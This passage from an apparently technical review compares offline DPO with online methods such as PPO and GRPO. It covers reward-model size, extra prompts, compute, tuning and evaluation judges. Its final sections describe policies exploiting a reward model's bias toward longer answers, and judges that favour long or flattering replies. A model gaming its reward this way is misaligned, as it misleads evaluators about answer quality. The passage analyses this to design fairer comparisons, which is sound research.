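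Several of their results fit this idea. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a DPO policy did, and a much smaller reward model chose among roughly 25 summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. The advantage of online DPO shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, which are much easier to write. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

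The results of the last two tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model didn't have the human summary as input, so its scores for new answers may have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would also remove the advantage of online training. The hypothesis is plausible for summarisation, but the experiments don't show that it explains PPO's advantage in general chat.

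Tang and colleagues also found that a separate preference model predicted labels better than a policy of the same size. Across their offline policies, however, those that predicted labels better did not tend to write better answers. Improving DPO's accuracy on the dataset is therefore not a reliable way to improve the policy's answers.

### Extra prompts and larger reward models

Two-stage training can use prompts that have no preference labels, because the reward model can score answers to them. In a strictly matched comparison, PPO should use only the prompts in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO and found almost no improvement.

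Ivison and colleagues varied the prompts and the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 13 billion parameters. The mixed prompts included more mathematics and coding.

| Reward model, trained on UltraFeedback | Prompts | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | Mixed | 54.5% | 61.9 |
| 70 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 62.8 |
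| 70 billion parameters | Mixed | 56.5% | 62.4 |

The larger reward model raised the average by 0.6 points, half as much as PPO's 1.2-point lead over DPO on this dataset. A study that compared PPO using the larger reward model with a 13-billion-parameter DPO policy would report an advantage of 1.8 points, a third of it from reward-model size. Most of the gain was in mathematics. Swamy and colleagues found little benefit from larger reward models for choosing summaries, so the benefit probably depends on how hard the answers are to judge.

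Targeted prompts had a larger effect on math. PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62% when it used prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on math prompts than on the prompts it was trained on, so extra prompts help only if the reward model can score the answers to them accurately.

### Computing power and tuning

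*DDO-RM* (2026) usefully distinguishes two ways to evaluate a method. Comparing it with DPO, which has no separate reward model, tests complete procedures, while comparing it with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers isolates how well each method uses the learned scores.

Runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of computing power. Swamy and colleagues generated and scored 25 summaries for each pair in their online runs, a step offline DPO did not need. After a first pass of offline DPO, a second pass on the same pairs did worse than a round of online DPO. Tang and colleagues matched runs by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and explicitly did not use computing power as their main basis for comparison.

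Sampling less often makes training somewhat more efficient. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a developer can generate answers in parallel if the policy that writes them stays fixed for many updates. DPO also trains on only two answers per prompt, while GRPO needs memory for the whole group. These savings in time and memory matter most for systems that take many steps to complete a task. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) trained research agents offline with about 21,000 pairs to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. A developer training such a system may reasonably accept a somewhat weaker policy.

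Unequal tuning can make either method look better. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, PPO did worse than the starting model at the baseline settings and overtook it only after further tuning. Tang and colleagues gave offline training an advantage by trying several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while online training used a single setting that earlier work had tuned extensively for summarisation. Swamy and colleagues also put considerable effort into offline DPO, and their version scored well above earlier published results. Neglect of the offline method is therefore unlikely to explain why online training did better in these two studies.

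A fair alternative to Li's single learning rate is to give each method the same tuning budget and choose its settings on separate prompts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes separate searches over learning rate, penalty strength and batch size for offline, length-adjusted and online DPO.

### Judges that favour length or resemble the labeller

If a reward model scores longer answers higher, online methods have many chances to exploit that bias. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during online chat training. They corrected for this by selecting each model's checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward and by using a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval. The online methods still had a large lead over offline DPO. The adjustment reduces the problem, but it doesn't measure whether a longer answer contains more useful information.

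Changing the judge changed the gaps between methods and, in one comparison, which method won. On AlpacaEval, online DPO led offline DPO by 30 points with GPT-4 as judge and by 22 points with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, online DPO was 3.7 points ahead of GRPO with GPT-4 as judge but 3.9 points behind with GPT-4o. *Apertus 1.5* warns that its scores are comparable only within each table, partly because the judges differ from those in its main results.

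A different problem arises when the same model labels the training pairs and judges the resulting policies, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Both routes learn from the same labels, which is equal treatment in one sense, but if the model were biased towards long or flattering answers, the route that learned this bias more thoroughly would appear better. Swamy and colleagues' main experiment avoids this overlap, because people labelled the summaries and GPT-4o was the judge.

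They also compared the policies without GPT-4o, by measuring how well each one fitted the human preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by this measure too, so the gain in their experiment doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. It may still depend on the original labellers' preferences, including any preference for longer answers, because the measure rewards agreement with their choices. To test that, researchers would need new human comparisons between answers of matched length from the two routes.
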